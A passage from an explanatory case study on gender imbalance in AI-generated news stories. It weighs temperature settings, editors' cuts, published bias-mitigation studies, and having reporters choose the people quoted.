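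**Word choice settings.** The site had set the temperature to 0.5 to make the stories more predictable, and this accounts for the largest single fall. Raising it would restore the 4 points but may also cause more factual errors. It would also leave the choice of interviewee to chance, which is no better for a model than for a reporter.

**Editors.** The drafts named 1,200 people, 240 of them women. Editors cut 100 people, 31 of them women, so women were 20% of the people named but 31% of those removed. Prejudice is one possible reason. Another is that the model tends to mention women near the end and editors shorten stories from the bottom. The site can check where in the drafts the removed people appeared. If position explains the cuts, the editors can shorten stories differently, or the site can prompt the model to use a different order.

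The sizes of these drops depend partly on the order of the comparisons, as in the council's experiment with samples and labels. The temperature might have mattered less if the base model had started closer to an even split.

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that writes news with GPT-4o, highlights sentences that a classifier labels as biased and offers neutral versions. Its rewriting lowered the estimated probability of bias by about 92%, according to the same kind of detector that flags the sentences. The system could help an editor with loaded phrases, but it may miss bias in the choice of sources. For example, a story that quotes three male bankers may not contain a single biased sentence to highlight.

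The site could also ask the model for balance. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) asked three models for fictional stories about people in 25 groups of occupations. Each model had to explain the imbalance in its characters, and the explanation then went into a new prompt that asked for equal proportions. Representation improved by 2% to 20%. However, each request was for 24 stories at once, so the model could balance men and women across the batch. A news model that writes one story at a time has no count of the men and women in the other 399. News stories also describe real people, whose gender can't be changed to improve the balance.

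The better remedy is to have reporters, not the model, choose the people in a story. The site has its reporters attach a list of relevant people to each headline, with their jobs and what they said. In a trial, women make up 26% of the people in the resulting stories, close to the reporters' own 27%. This is consistent with Steen and Markert's results, in which models chose fairly evenly among people already in the text but added mostly men when they made people up. The list should also reduce the effect of temperature, because it leaves the model fewer open choices.

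The reporters' banking stories would still differ from the rest of the site by 3 points, and no change to the model would close that gap. The site could ask its reporters to interview more women in banking, or it could decide that 27% is fair for an industry in which men hold most of the senior jobs and use that figure as the ideal in its next count.
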